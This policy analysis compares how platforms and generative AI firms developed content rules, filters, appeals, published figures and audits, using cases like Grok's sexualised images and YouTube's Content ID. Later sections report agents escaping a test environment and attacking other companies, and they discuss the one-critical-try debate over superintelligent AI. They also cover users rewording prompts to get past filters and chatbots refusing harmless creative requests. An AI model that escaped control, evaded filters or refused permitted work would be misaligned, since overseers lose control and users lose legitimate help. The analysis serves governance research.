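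Users also value knowing that nobody can change or withdraw a model they rely on. The same permanence makes a dangerous release impossible to undo, so the disagreement is mostly about which models are dangerous enough to hold back. The case for release is strong for a model that adds little to what an attacker could already do, but much weaker for one that could do what the Astra models did to Zero Energy.

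Defenders can use the months before open models catch up to find and repair software flaws with the strongest closed models, through programmes such as Daybreak Blue, while attackers still lack an unguarded equivalent. This head start is less useful in biology, because a software company can send out a repair in days but a new vaccine takes far longer.

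## How long each step took and what set the pace

Defenders may have only a few months to prepare before open-weight models catch up with a new ability. YouTube once moved that fast, introducing a matching tool four months after Viacom's mass notice. But Microsoft did not have PhotoDNA in use until six years after the US Attorney General first asked technology companies to deal with child abuse images.

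The table below compares the eight cases. A dash means that the step has not happened, or that nobody has published enough to show when it did.

| Case | Abuse at scale | Written rule | Automated tool | Appeal | Published figures | Independent check | Enforced legal duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright on YouTube | Feb 2007 | — | June 2007 | 2005 (counter-notice) | Dec 2021 | 2025 | — |
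| Child abuse images | 2003 | — | 2009 | — | — | 2024 (on substitute photos) | — |
| Speech on Facebook | Aug 2017 | Apr 2018 (full text) | By 2019 | Apr 2018 | From late 2017 | 2020 | July 2019 |
| Illegal posts under European law | — | 2017 (NetzDG), 2022 (DSA) | — | By Feb 2024 | July 2018 | — | July 2019 (NetzDG), Dec 2025 (DSA) |
| Grok's sexualised images | Dec 2025 | Jan 2026 | Jan 2026 | — | — | Jan 2026 | Jan 2026 (national bans, no fine) |
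| Copyright in AI outputs | June 2025 | Sept 2025 (Sora) | By Oct 2025 | — | — | Aug 2025 | Nov 2025 (under appeal) |
| Suicide and violence in chats | Oct 2025 | Feb 2026 (police referrals) | By June 2025 | — | Due early 2027 | — | — |
| Biology and cyber misuse | — | Dec 2023 | By June 2026 | — | — | 2026 | — |

Some of these entries are judgement calls. Facebook's abuse date is the start of the army's campaign in Myanmar, although the company had a rule against hate speech long before that. The written rule in the European row is a statute. Facebook's 2019 fine appears in two rows because it is relevant to both. The biology and cyber row has no abuse date because the companies wrote their rules in advance.

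### Three intervals

| Interval | Case | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse to tool | Grok | 2 weeks |
| Abuse to tool | YouTube | 4 months |
| Abuse to tool | Child abuse images | About 6 years |
| Tool to published figures | Chatbots | At least a year and a half, if OpenAI keeps to its plan |
| Tool to published figures | YouTube | 14½ years |
| Law proposed to first penalty | Digital Services Act | 5 years |

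The length of the first interval depends a lot on the starting point. Counting from June 2025, when a post about Grok undressing women drew 27 million views, xAI took seven months, not two weeks. Counting from the site's launch, YouTube's tool took about two years. A figure below six years for child abuse images is hard to justify, and the figure rises to eight if the end point is Facebook's adoption of PhotoDNA.

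The five years for the Digital Services Act (DSA) consisted of roughly 22 months to adopt the law, ten until the strictest duties applied, four until the Commission opened a case against X, and 24 until it issued a fine. More than half of that time came after the law had passed. Passing it was not unusually slow. EU laws that Parliament and the member states settled at first reading took 17 months on average between 2019 and 2024, and those that went to a second reading took 39, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2024).

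### What could explain the pace

Bad publicity and lawsuits produce quick fixes. OpenAI dropped Sora's opt-out rule three days after launch and added parental controls a month after Adam Raine's parents sued. X added its main blocks on Grok two days after Ofcom opened an investigation. This explanation fits the biology and cyber filters least well, since OpenAI published its framework without a disaster or a lawsuit to prompt it. Pressure also seems to fade after the first fix. YouTube settled with Viacom in 2014 but published no regular reports on Content ID for another seven years.

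A clear definition of the forbidden material makes a tool easier to build, because a company doesn't first have to argue about what to block. But it doesn't give anyone a reason to start. Child abuse images have the clearest definition of all, yet PhotoDNA, the tool for detecting them, came two years after YouTube's tool for copyright, which is much harder to define. A clear definition mattered more for sharing tools, since NCMEC's list has one standard and the terrorism database has none.

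Record labels earn money from Content ID's matches and nobody earns any from PhotoDNA's, which probably explains a good part of the difference in speed. Advertisers can have a similar effect on speech rules. *Empire and the megamachine* argues that their aversion to risk has pushed social media companies to emphasise "brand safety", which means keeping advertisements away from material that embarrasses the advertiser. The biology and cyber filters fit this pattern worst too, because they annoy paying customers, and Anthropic's data-retention rule for Fable costs it some business. The developers may expect a disaster to cost them far more, but avoiding a loss is a different motive from being paid for each match.

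Legal duties work best at getting platforms to publish figures. Facebook's first report under NetzDG came out about half a year after the law's duties began. YouTube had to report on German complaints for 2018 but had no such duty for Content ID, and its first Content ID figures covered 2021. X's launch of Grok's image editor fits this pattern least. X had been under the DSA's strictest duties since August 2023 and, Ofcom notes, under British duties on illegal content since 17 March 2025. It still launched the editor without adequate safeguards, and its three risk reports to the Commission did not mention Grok.

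Size may matter as much as any of these. *The Bureaucratization of the Internet* (2026) traced the rules of communities on Reddit, where volunteers moderate most of the forums, from 2011 to 2023. The rules went from minimal to formal and comprehensive, partly because the communities grew. The other forums did not follow a pattern set by the popular ones. Volunteers have no advertising revenue to protect, so some of Facebook's rule-making may have come from growth rather than scandal. However, Reddit's own interventions also changed how rules spread, and a large user base did not lead to a large safety team at xAI, which had two or three people working on safety while Grok had tens of millions of users.

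### Why penalties come last

The Commission opened its case against X in December 2023 and issued preliminary findings about seven months later, in July 2024, but the final decision took another 17 months (EU Law Analysis, 2025). If X carries out its remedy plan on time, in January 2027, its advertising archive will meet the Commission's terms about three years after the case began.

Part of this delay protects the company, because the regulator has to hear its reply and gather evidence that can survive a court challenge. DSA Observatory's *Waiting for the DSA's Big Enforcement Moment*, written before the first fine, adds that the Commission had to build its enforcement staff almost from scratch. For comparison, it cites the Google Shopping competition case, in which the Commission took almost seven years to reach a decision. Google's appeals then took more than seven years, according to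 *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap* (Zenner and Koomen, 2026). If X's challenge to the first DSA fine lasted as long, the courts would settle it at the end of 2032.

Zenner and Koomen also blame politics. The Commission enforces digital law while it negotiates trade and security with the United States. In 2025, after American tariff threats, it delayed decisions against Apple and Meta under a related law, the Digital Markets Act. Zenner and Koomen suspect that the Commission sometimes holds back without being asked. That is hard to prove, but the independent enforcement agency they propose would at least remove the temptation. They also doubt that a single €120 million fine is enough to change the conduct of a company with X's backing.

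The Commission fined Temu in May 2026 largely for a risk assessment from 2024, as Loyens & Loeff's *The Commission takes the lead* explains. An AI developer may replace its main model several times over such a gap, so a fine could concern a model that nobody uses any more.

British law has an emergency route, but it is slow. Ofcom can ask a court to cut a service off from payment providers, advertisers or internet access. According to Oliver Griffiths, who runs Ofcom's online safety work, an interim order requires about as much evidence as a full one. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, Griffiths (2026) suggested that Parliament consider letting Ofcom itself order a company to act in urgent cases. Such a power might have mattered in the first week of January, when Grok was posting hundreds of thousands of images a day. In September, Ofcom (2026) was still warning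 companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against intimate images and deepfakes.

### Fast steps and slow steps

The steps that let other people see a company's mistakes took longest: appeals, published figures and independent checks. A company can write rules and build filters alone, and both make it look responsible. Facebook was 14 years old when it began letting users contest the removal of individual posts. YouTube was 16 when it published its first Content ID figures and about 20 when outside researchers reported the first large test of the system. YouTube's counter-notice is an exception because Congress had written it into law before the site existed.

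None of the slow steps required an invention. YouTube could presumably have counted its claims and disputes in 2008, and Facebook produced figures under NetzDG within half a year. Outside checks can also be quick if the evidence is public. AI Forensics published its analysis of Grok's pictures a week after the editing feature launched, because the pictures were posts that anyone could collect. Outsiders could not have done the same for pictures that people made privately in the Grok app. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* records that Ofcom followed on 17 February 2026 by announcing that its researchers would test both services, using accounts and devices it controlled.

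Speed did not guarantee quality. Facebook's quick NetzDG report left out so many complaints that Germany fined the company for it.

### Whether AI companies are moving faster

Frontier AI developers have moved faster than the platforms did on rules and filters, but this is weak evidence that they are faster overall, because they started after the platforms had spent more than a decade working out what such rules look like. The steps that took the platforms longest are a fairer comparison.

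In 2020, 16 years after its launch, Facebook published its first estimate of how much hate speech people saw on the platform. OpenAI published its estimate of how many users showed signs of suicidal planning about three years after ChatGPT's launch. It also plans to start publishing regular reports on police referrals in early 2027, when ChatGPT will be four years old. YouTube and Facebook had nothing comparable at that age. OpenAI's lead is smaller when measured in users, because ChatGPT already had about 800 million weekly users when the suicidal planning estimate came out. Nobody outside OpenAI has checked that estimate.

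Independent checks on frontier AI are further along than they were on platforms, but only for some dangers. SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release, with the classifiers switched off, and found a fault that OpenAI then fixed. No outsider has had that kind of access to Content ID in nineteen years. Outsiders have no such access, however, to the long private conversations with chatbots at the centre of the suicide lawsuits. Privacy may be part of the reason, since a biology test doesn't need real users' messages. The difference also suits the company, which chooses the testers and can stop inviting them.

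AI companies have made the least progress on appeals. OpenAI's vetted access may let a biologist bypass the filter, but it does not provide a way to appeal a refusal. A refusal also leaves nothing to restore, unlike a post that Facebook removed.

AI companies began publishing figures and undergoing outside tests earlier in their histories than the platforms did, but they still offer hardly any appeals. Pressure from regulators probably explains some of this speed, since the EU imposed its strictest duties on Facebook when it was 19 years old and on ChatGPT before it was four.

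### Delays in other technologies

Lawyers call the gap between new technology and slower law the "pacing problem". *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) says it leaves lawmakers to choose between acting without enough facts and doing nothing. *Regulatory lags for new technology*, a set of notes posted on the forum LessWrong in 2013, found few studies that compile such delays and estimated some by hand. For example, people were using homemade devices to cheat the American telephone network by the mid-1960s, but the main hacking laws came about twenty years later, in the mid-1980s. A comment under the notes adds that, after the Wright brothers' first flight, the United States took 23 years to pass a federal aviation safety law and Britain took 17 to pass its own.

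The platforms look ordinary on that scale, with fifteen years between Facebook's launch and its NetzDG fine. The comparisons are rough because a first flight is not evidence of abuse, and the notes leave out technologies that nobody thought worth regulating.

The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the American stock market, also acted very quickly after share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes on 6 May 2010. On 10 June it published new rules for halting trade in a falling share. It already had authority over the exchanges, and the exchanges already had circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices drop too far. TikTok withdrew its rewards scheme two days after the European Commission opened a case. There too the regulator had existing powers, and TikTok had only one feature to switch off. Grok's image editor was also a single feature, but in January 2026 Ofcom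 had no power to order an immediate stop.

A better check would use dates that researchers collected in the same way across many technologies. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) comes closest in method. It asked experts on particular environmental and health hazards to date the early warnings and trace what people did with them, and a second volume followed in 2013. But it covers only selected hazards, so it can't give a typical delay either. For AI in robots and other machines, *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026) proposes indicators such as how late reports arrive and how long institutions take to respond, but leaves testing them to future pilot projects.

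### How far to trust the dates

Eight cases are too few to separate the five explanations, especially since some companies appear more than once. Four of the eight are also very recent. A dash in Grok's row means that a step has not happened, or has left no public trace, after less than a year. YouTube's row would also have been nearly empty at that age. Even if Grok's figures don't appear until 2028, the delay will be shorter than YouTube's.

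The dates also don't show how well each measure worked. Grok has an entry for an automated tool because X blocked the most obvious requests in January 2026. But The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that Reuters found Grok still making sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented. PhotoDNA, which detects child sexual abuse material, has an entry for 2009, but in November 2026 Ofcom was still telling sites and apps to introduce more robust measures against that material (*Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online*, 2026).

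Companies' internal work is harder to date than their announcements. Klonick's *The New Governors* (2018) used interviews, archived material and internal documents to describe how Facebook, Twitter and YouTube moderate content. Regulators' work can be nearly as hard to trace. *The Role of Requests for Information in Governing Digital Platforms* (2025), a study of the case against X, found DSA enforcement "substantially opaque" because few of the legal documents are public.

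The largest bias probably comes from looking at firms that survived and grew. YouTube, Facebook and OpenAI are rich enough to build classifiers and prominent enough for journalists to record when they did. Most companies registered with NCMEC's CyberTipline reported nothing in 2025, and most of the leading nudification sites were still available in the EU when the ban on them began. For many small services, most columns would be blank, and a table of typical companies would show much slower progress than this one.

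## Which lessons carry over to generative models and which do not

A platform safeguard will work for an AI developer only if the developer has what made it work on the platform. For example, PhotoDNA needed a list of known pictures, and Facebook's appeals needed removed posts that could be restored. People who have compared the two industries disagree about how many of these conditions AI developers meet.

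### How alike the two industries are

Appel's feature-by-feature comparison found mostly differences of degree, and she thinks many of the lessons carry over. She suggests that AI companies borrow the platforms' milder penalties, such as warnings and strikes, and that lawmakers consider audits like those the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires. She also noted in 2024 that platforms relied on advertising while AI companies leaned towards subscriptions. That difference has since shrunk because OpenAI now shows advertisements to some ChatGPT users, as Belli points out in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* (2026).

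In Forum AI's *Speed-Running Content Moderation*, a former member of Meta's generative AI safety team writes that the team faced all at once the dilemmas platforms had met over fifteen years, and without one of the platforms' best tools. Platform staff had learned that abusers could easily disguise the words of a post, for instance by misspelling a slur, but could not so easily disguise how it spread. A misinformation classifier might barely use the text and rely instead on how fast accounts reshared the post. A chatbot's reply usually goes to one person, so there is no resharing to study. The developer can still look for patterns across accounts, but it depends far more on judging the words.

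The same writer puts the AI industry roughly where social media was in 2010. The comparison fits appeals but seems too harsh on outside testing, which AI companies accepted earlier in their histories than platforms did. Forum AI evaluates chatbots' answers, so it stands to gain if the industry needs outside evaluators.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's effects to be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by how fast the models improve. Two of them had argued this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which also counts electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. On this view, existing institutions remain useful but need serious reform. Appeals and audits came slowly to platforms, which supports their view.

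People can misuse AI without any organisation having to change first. A hospital may take years to adopt an AI model, but Grok's users needed no training or budget to make millions of sexualised pictures in nine days. If institutions slow AI down, they will probably slow the response to abuse more than the abuse itself.

### Learning from accidents

Platforms learned mostly from harm that had already happened. Facebook tightened its rules on live broadcasts after the Christchurch attack, and after Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI similarly changed its criteria for calling the police. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for two decades, argues that this way of learning will fail with AI far more intelligent than people, because the first serious failure could kill everyone.

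Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, compares the problem to operating a space probe. In November 1982 NASA sent its Viking 1 lander on Mars a software update to protect the battery. NASA had planned for mistakes, but the update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could not receive a correction. Yudkowsky argues that experiments on weaker models cannot show what a stronger one would do, because a weaker model that reasons correctly would conclude that it could not win.

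The AI researcher Paul Christiano answered an earlier version of the argument in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepts that humanity gets only one critical try, but expects researchers to learn a lot from experiments and failures before it. Carlsmith (2024), in *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, also says that people can learn from failures short of catastrophe. Yudkowsky's defenders replied in the comments on *Irretrievability* that he had never denied this, and that the question was whether people would learn enough. Another commenter objected that the post gives no way to estimate how much they will learn. That objection seems right, and it applies to the optimists too.

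The dispute is about AI that acts against people, so it does not apply directly to rules about what users may request. After most mistakes in content rules, the company can try again. OpenAI dropped its opt-out rule for characters such as SpongeBob, and the brief episode probably cost the studios little. A woman whose sexualised picture has spread cannot undo the harm, but xAI could still protect the next woman. But releasing workable instructions for a pandemic could kill more people than any lesson from the mistake would justify.

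Failures that do limited damage can let an industry learn without a disaster. In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Bhardwaj describes AI firms as hostages of one another, since one reckless firm can push the others to follow, and recommends the nuclear industry's self-regulation as a model. American nuclear operators founded their own safety body in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, which released little radiation.

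AI developers have also had warnings. Millar (2026), in *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge*, recounts that OpenAI admitted in July 2026 that its agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face's systems. Google announced in September that its Gemini models had hacked three companies in May. Millar does not think the industry has responded well.

### What fourteen AI tools put in their rules

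Written rules have carried over most easily, because platforms had already worked out what to forbid and AI companies needed only to write it down.

*I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines policies collected in late 2024 from fourteen American tools that generate text or images, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Midjourney. It found that they forbid similar categories of material to the policies of online communities and set similar penalties for accounts. The AI policies differ mainly in covering both what the user types and what the tool makes. Most also try to control what users later do with the output, which a company can hardly enforce.

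| What the policy contains | Tools out of 14 |
|---|---|
| A ban on getting round the tool's restrictions | 14 |
| Specific limits on what users may generate | 13 |
| A statement that users are responsible for what they make | 12 |
| A mention of automated detection | 7 |
| A mention of human review | 5 |
| A way to report harmful output in general | 5 |
| A clear way to appeal without going to law | 5 |

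Nearly every company had copied the platforms' restrictions on users, but only about a third had copied the ways for users to answer back.

AI companies' policies are also short. Meta's rules for its social networks run to about 80 pages and its policy for Meta AI to just over three, according to *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations* (Carozza and Nossel, 2025). Carozza and Nossel, who both sit on Meta's Oversight Board, call the AI policies "paper-thin" and expect brief bans on "impersonation" or "disinformation" to cause the same arguments over interpretation that platforms had.

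The comparison is a little unfair, because OpenAI and Anthropic also publish long documents about how their models should behave. But those documents mostly describe what a good reply looks like, and a user whose request fails still has to guess which rule she broke. Users complained on Reddit that image generators blocked particular words with no published list. One believed that "headshot" had triggered a violence filter when he wanted a portrait.

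### When a model refuses

An appeal works only if the user knows that somebody made a decision and why, and if someone else then reviews the decision with the power to restore something the user lost.

A novelist who asks a chatbot for a murder scene can recognise an outright refusal, but if the chatbot writes a scene in which nobody gets hurt, she cannot tell whether a rule, a filter or the model's general training produced it. Gao and colleagues also analysed 130 Reddit posts and 3,839 comments about six of the tools, and found users complaining that their stories came back plain or relentlessly positive.

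Asking the chatbot to explain a decision may not help, because a filter outside the model may have made it, in which case the model's explanation is only a guess. One user asked ChatGPT why it had censored one of four pencil sketches of foxes, and it replied that it did not know. Gemini told another user that a video script involving hypnosis and finger snaps could be dangerous and needed a professional.

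The novelist's obvious remedy is to reword her request. DreamStudio, an image generator, told users who were unhappy with a blurred picture to try a different prompt. This is much quicker than a platform appeal, and it can work because the filters are inconsistent. One user could not get a picture of Batman marrying Catwoman but got one of Nightwing marrying Starfire. But all fourteen tools forbid users to bypass their restrictions, so repeatedly rewording a refused request comes close to breaking the rules. One user received so many warnings that he became afraid to try new ideas and stopped using the tool.

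The appeals that companies offer mostly cover accounts. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* directs people to a form if they think the company has wrongly suspended or closed their account. OpenAI's *Transparency & Content Moderation* invites anyone who disagrees with the company's enforcement to write in, but says only that OpenAI "may" explain its reasons and "may" reassess.

The 2024 figures below come from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025). The appeals figures for the later period come from *Public Data* by No AI Lockout, a campaign site that reproduces Anthropic's figures.

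| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 |

Only 3% to 4% of appeals against Anthropic's bans succeeded, whereas YouTube uploaders win two thirds of their Content ID disputes. YouTube's rate is high partly because a dispute succeeds if the claimant never replies. Anthropic judges its own bans, so a low success rate could mean that most bans were right or that its reviewers rarely change their minds. The appeal figures don't cover refusals.

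A developer could probably afford to have people review appeals against refusals. Suppose a chatbot refuses a million requests a day and users appeal 1% of them. At five minutes each, the 10,000 appeals would take about 830 hours, a day's work for roughly 100 reviewers. Users would choose to submit their conversations, so reading them would raise fewer privacy problems than routine monitoring does. The developer would also learn which refusals annoyed people enough to appeal.

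Some cases would stay hard, because a reviewer who cannot tell whether a biologist is honest has little more information than the filter had. OpenAI's vetted access suits a university laboratory but not a student working alone.

European law gives platform users more than this. Independent bodies settle users' disputes with platforms and charge the users nothing, according to DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, and they also hear cases in which a platform left up content a user had reported. One such body is still pushing platforms to tell it consistently whether they have carried out its non-binding decisions, according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026).

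The right covers disputes with online platforms, but the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, so it is doubtful that the novelist could take her murder scene to Appeals Centre Europe. Legislators largely drafted the DSA before chatbots were in wide use, as the payments news site PYMNTS noted before the designation.

### People who never see the output

A user can complain when a model wrongly refuses. But a man who uses an image generator to make a fake nude picture of a colleague won't report it, and the colleague doesn't know it exists.

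Carozza and Nossel want people to be able to object to output they think is false, defamatory, hateful or harmful, get a reply, and reach a human being if the harm is severe. They also want the chatbot not to generate the same material again. This would help people who find out what a chatbot has said about them. Carozza and Nossel mention a Minnesota solar contractor who went to court over false AI reports that he had been accused of deceptive sales practices. Someone in his position can check a chatbot by asking it about his own firm. But the developer can't fix the problem by deleting a single statement. It has to stop the model from making the claim in any wording, which requires a classifier and will sometimes fail.

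If someone posts the output on a platform, the victim can use the platform's complaint procedure. Platforms also increasingly label AI-made posts, which *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) describes as the best-known approach, but a label leaves the picture online. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* and Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) both describe ways for users to report illegal content, but these help only if somebody has seen the content and objects to it.

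When harmful output stays private, someone else has to look for it on behalf of the people it harms. Developers do some of this with classifiers, but they are checking their own products. Outsiders can pose as customers, as the music publishers' investigators did with Claude. This won't find a fake nude of a particular woman, but it can show whether a tool will make one of a stranger on request. Regular tests by a body that answers to potential victims rather than the developer would come closest to giving her a representative.

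### Lists of known material

Fingerprint matching works only when the same material reappears. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* describes how NCMEC received more than a million reports in a single day in 2023 because of one viral meme, and coped only because software could group the copies. Software could not group a million different AI-generated images this way.

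Hash lists therefore help developers mainly with uploads and training data. Even known material takes some effort to list. In early 2024 the terrorism database held more than 2.3 million hashes for 408,000 distinct items, an average of between five and six per item.

Sharing a list also works only if companies want to block the same things. AI developers broadly agree on blocking jailbreaks and requests for help building weapons, so they could share descriptions of attacks the way platforms share hashes of files. In 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry body, agreed to exchange information about threats and weaknesses in their models. Such information goes out of date faster than a hash, because a wording that defeats one model may stop working after an update. It may also fail on other models.

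A shared list of banned customers would last longer and could stop a dangerous person from moving to a rival chatbot. It would also make mistaken bans much worse. One Reddit user said it took five months to recover an account that OpenAI had closed over image requests. With a shared list, he might have lost access to every major chatbot for that long.

### Figures and outside tests

AI developers have better data for published figures than platforms do. Facebook has to estimate what billions of people saw in their feeds, while a developer that keeps its chats has a record of each request and the reply to it. Its staff could label a random sample and publish how often the model answered when it should have refused and how often it refused when it should have answered.

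Companies mostly publish counts of their own actions. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as it had reported for the previous six months (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2026). Like the platforms' counts of removals, the figure does not show why bans rose. OpenAI reports that governments made 28 emergency requests for user data in the same period, which measures police demand for data rather than ChatGPT's behavior.

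Privacy is the main obstacle to better figures. Belli points out that a social network has to infer from the pictures someone clicks on that they own a dog, while chatbot users state their interests directly and may type secrets they have told nobody. Staff who label a sample of conversations will read some of those secrets. Software that summarises conversations, as Anthropic's does, reduces the intrusion, but readers of the figures then have to trust the software.

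An outside audit needs access that the company cannot withdraw when it dislikes the results. Belli co-founded Twitter's team for machine learning ethics in 2017, when platforms were starting to let researchers see internal data, and later saw platforms restrict researchers' access. In 2021 Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political advertising. Twitter ended free data access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed its monitoring tool CrowdTangle in 2024.

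Outside testers of AI models now depend on invitations in much the same way. Belli considers the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 the most meaningful laws on AI testing, but says both rely mainly on the companies' own assessments.

A researcher with an ordinary account can still test how a chatbot responds to her own questions, but she cannot see other people's conversations unless they donate them. Even her own tests may break the rules, since checking whether a filter works means trying to get past it. Appel points to proposals, first for social media and more recently for generative AI, for a legal "safe harbor" that would protect researchers doing legitimate work.

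Belli takes as his model food law, which defines "safe" and has national authorities take samples to check. A chatbot is harder to sample than food because chance affects each reply and some failures appear only in long conversations. An inspector would have to run such conversations many times, which is expensive, but an authority that can already run simulated cyberattacks could easily afford it.

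### People who know the work

Facebook's worst failure in Myanmar came from having too few people who could read what users reported. An AI developer can partly make up for such a shortage, because a model that writes Burmese can also screen it, but the developer still needs Burmese speakers to notice when the model is wrong. Appel observed in 2024 that AI companies, or at least the start-ups, were more concentrated in the United States than social media companies, and urged them to open local offices. According to Carozza and Nossel, OpenAI's products were available in more than 150 countries when it set up a mental health council, but every member except one Briton came from North America. Such a group may know little about how families in Manila or Nairobi respond to a suicidal teenager.

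Experience moves between the industries mostly when people change jobs. Dave Willner, who drafted Facebook's first long rulebook, ran trust and safety at OpenAI from 2022 to 2023. Ben Nimmo, who had tracked influence campaigns at Meta, wrote OpenAI's May 2024 report on such campaigns, which Appel describes as the first from a generative AI company. Belli worked at Twitter and then helped with the EU's rules on researchers' access to platform data. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* notes that many trust and safety jobs closely resemble jobs in AI safety, which makes these moves easier.

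Job cuts break these connections. After Musk bought Twitter, he announced a new content moderation council and two months later dissolved the company's existing council of outside advisers. A company that cuts its safety staff keeps its written rules but loses the people who know why a rule has an exception and whom to call in a crisis. Owning a platform doesn't replace those people. X had years of moderation experience and the same owner as xAI, but its safety staff still struggled to find out whom at xAI to warn about Grok.
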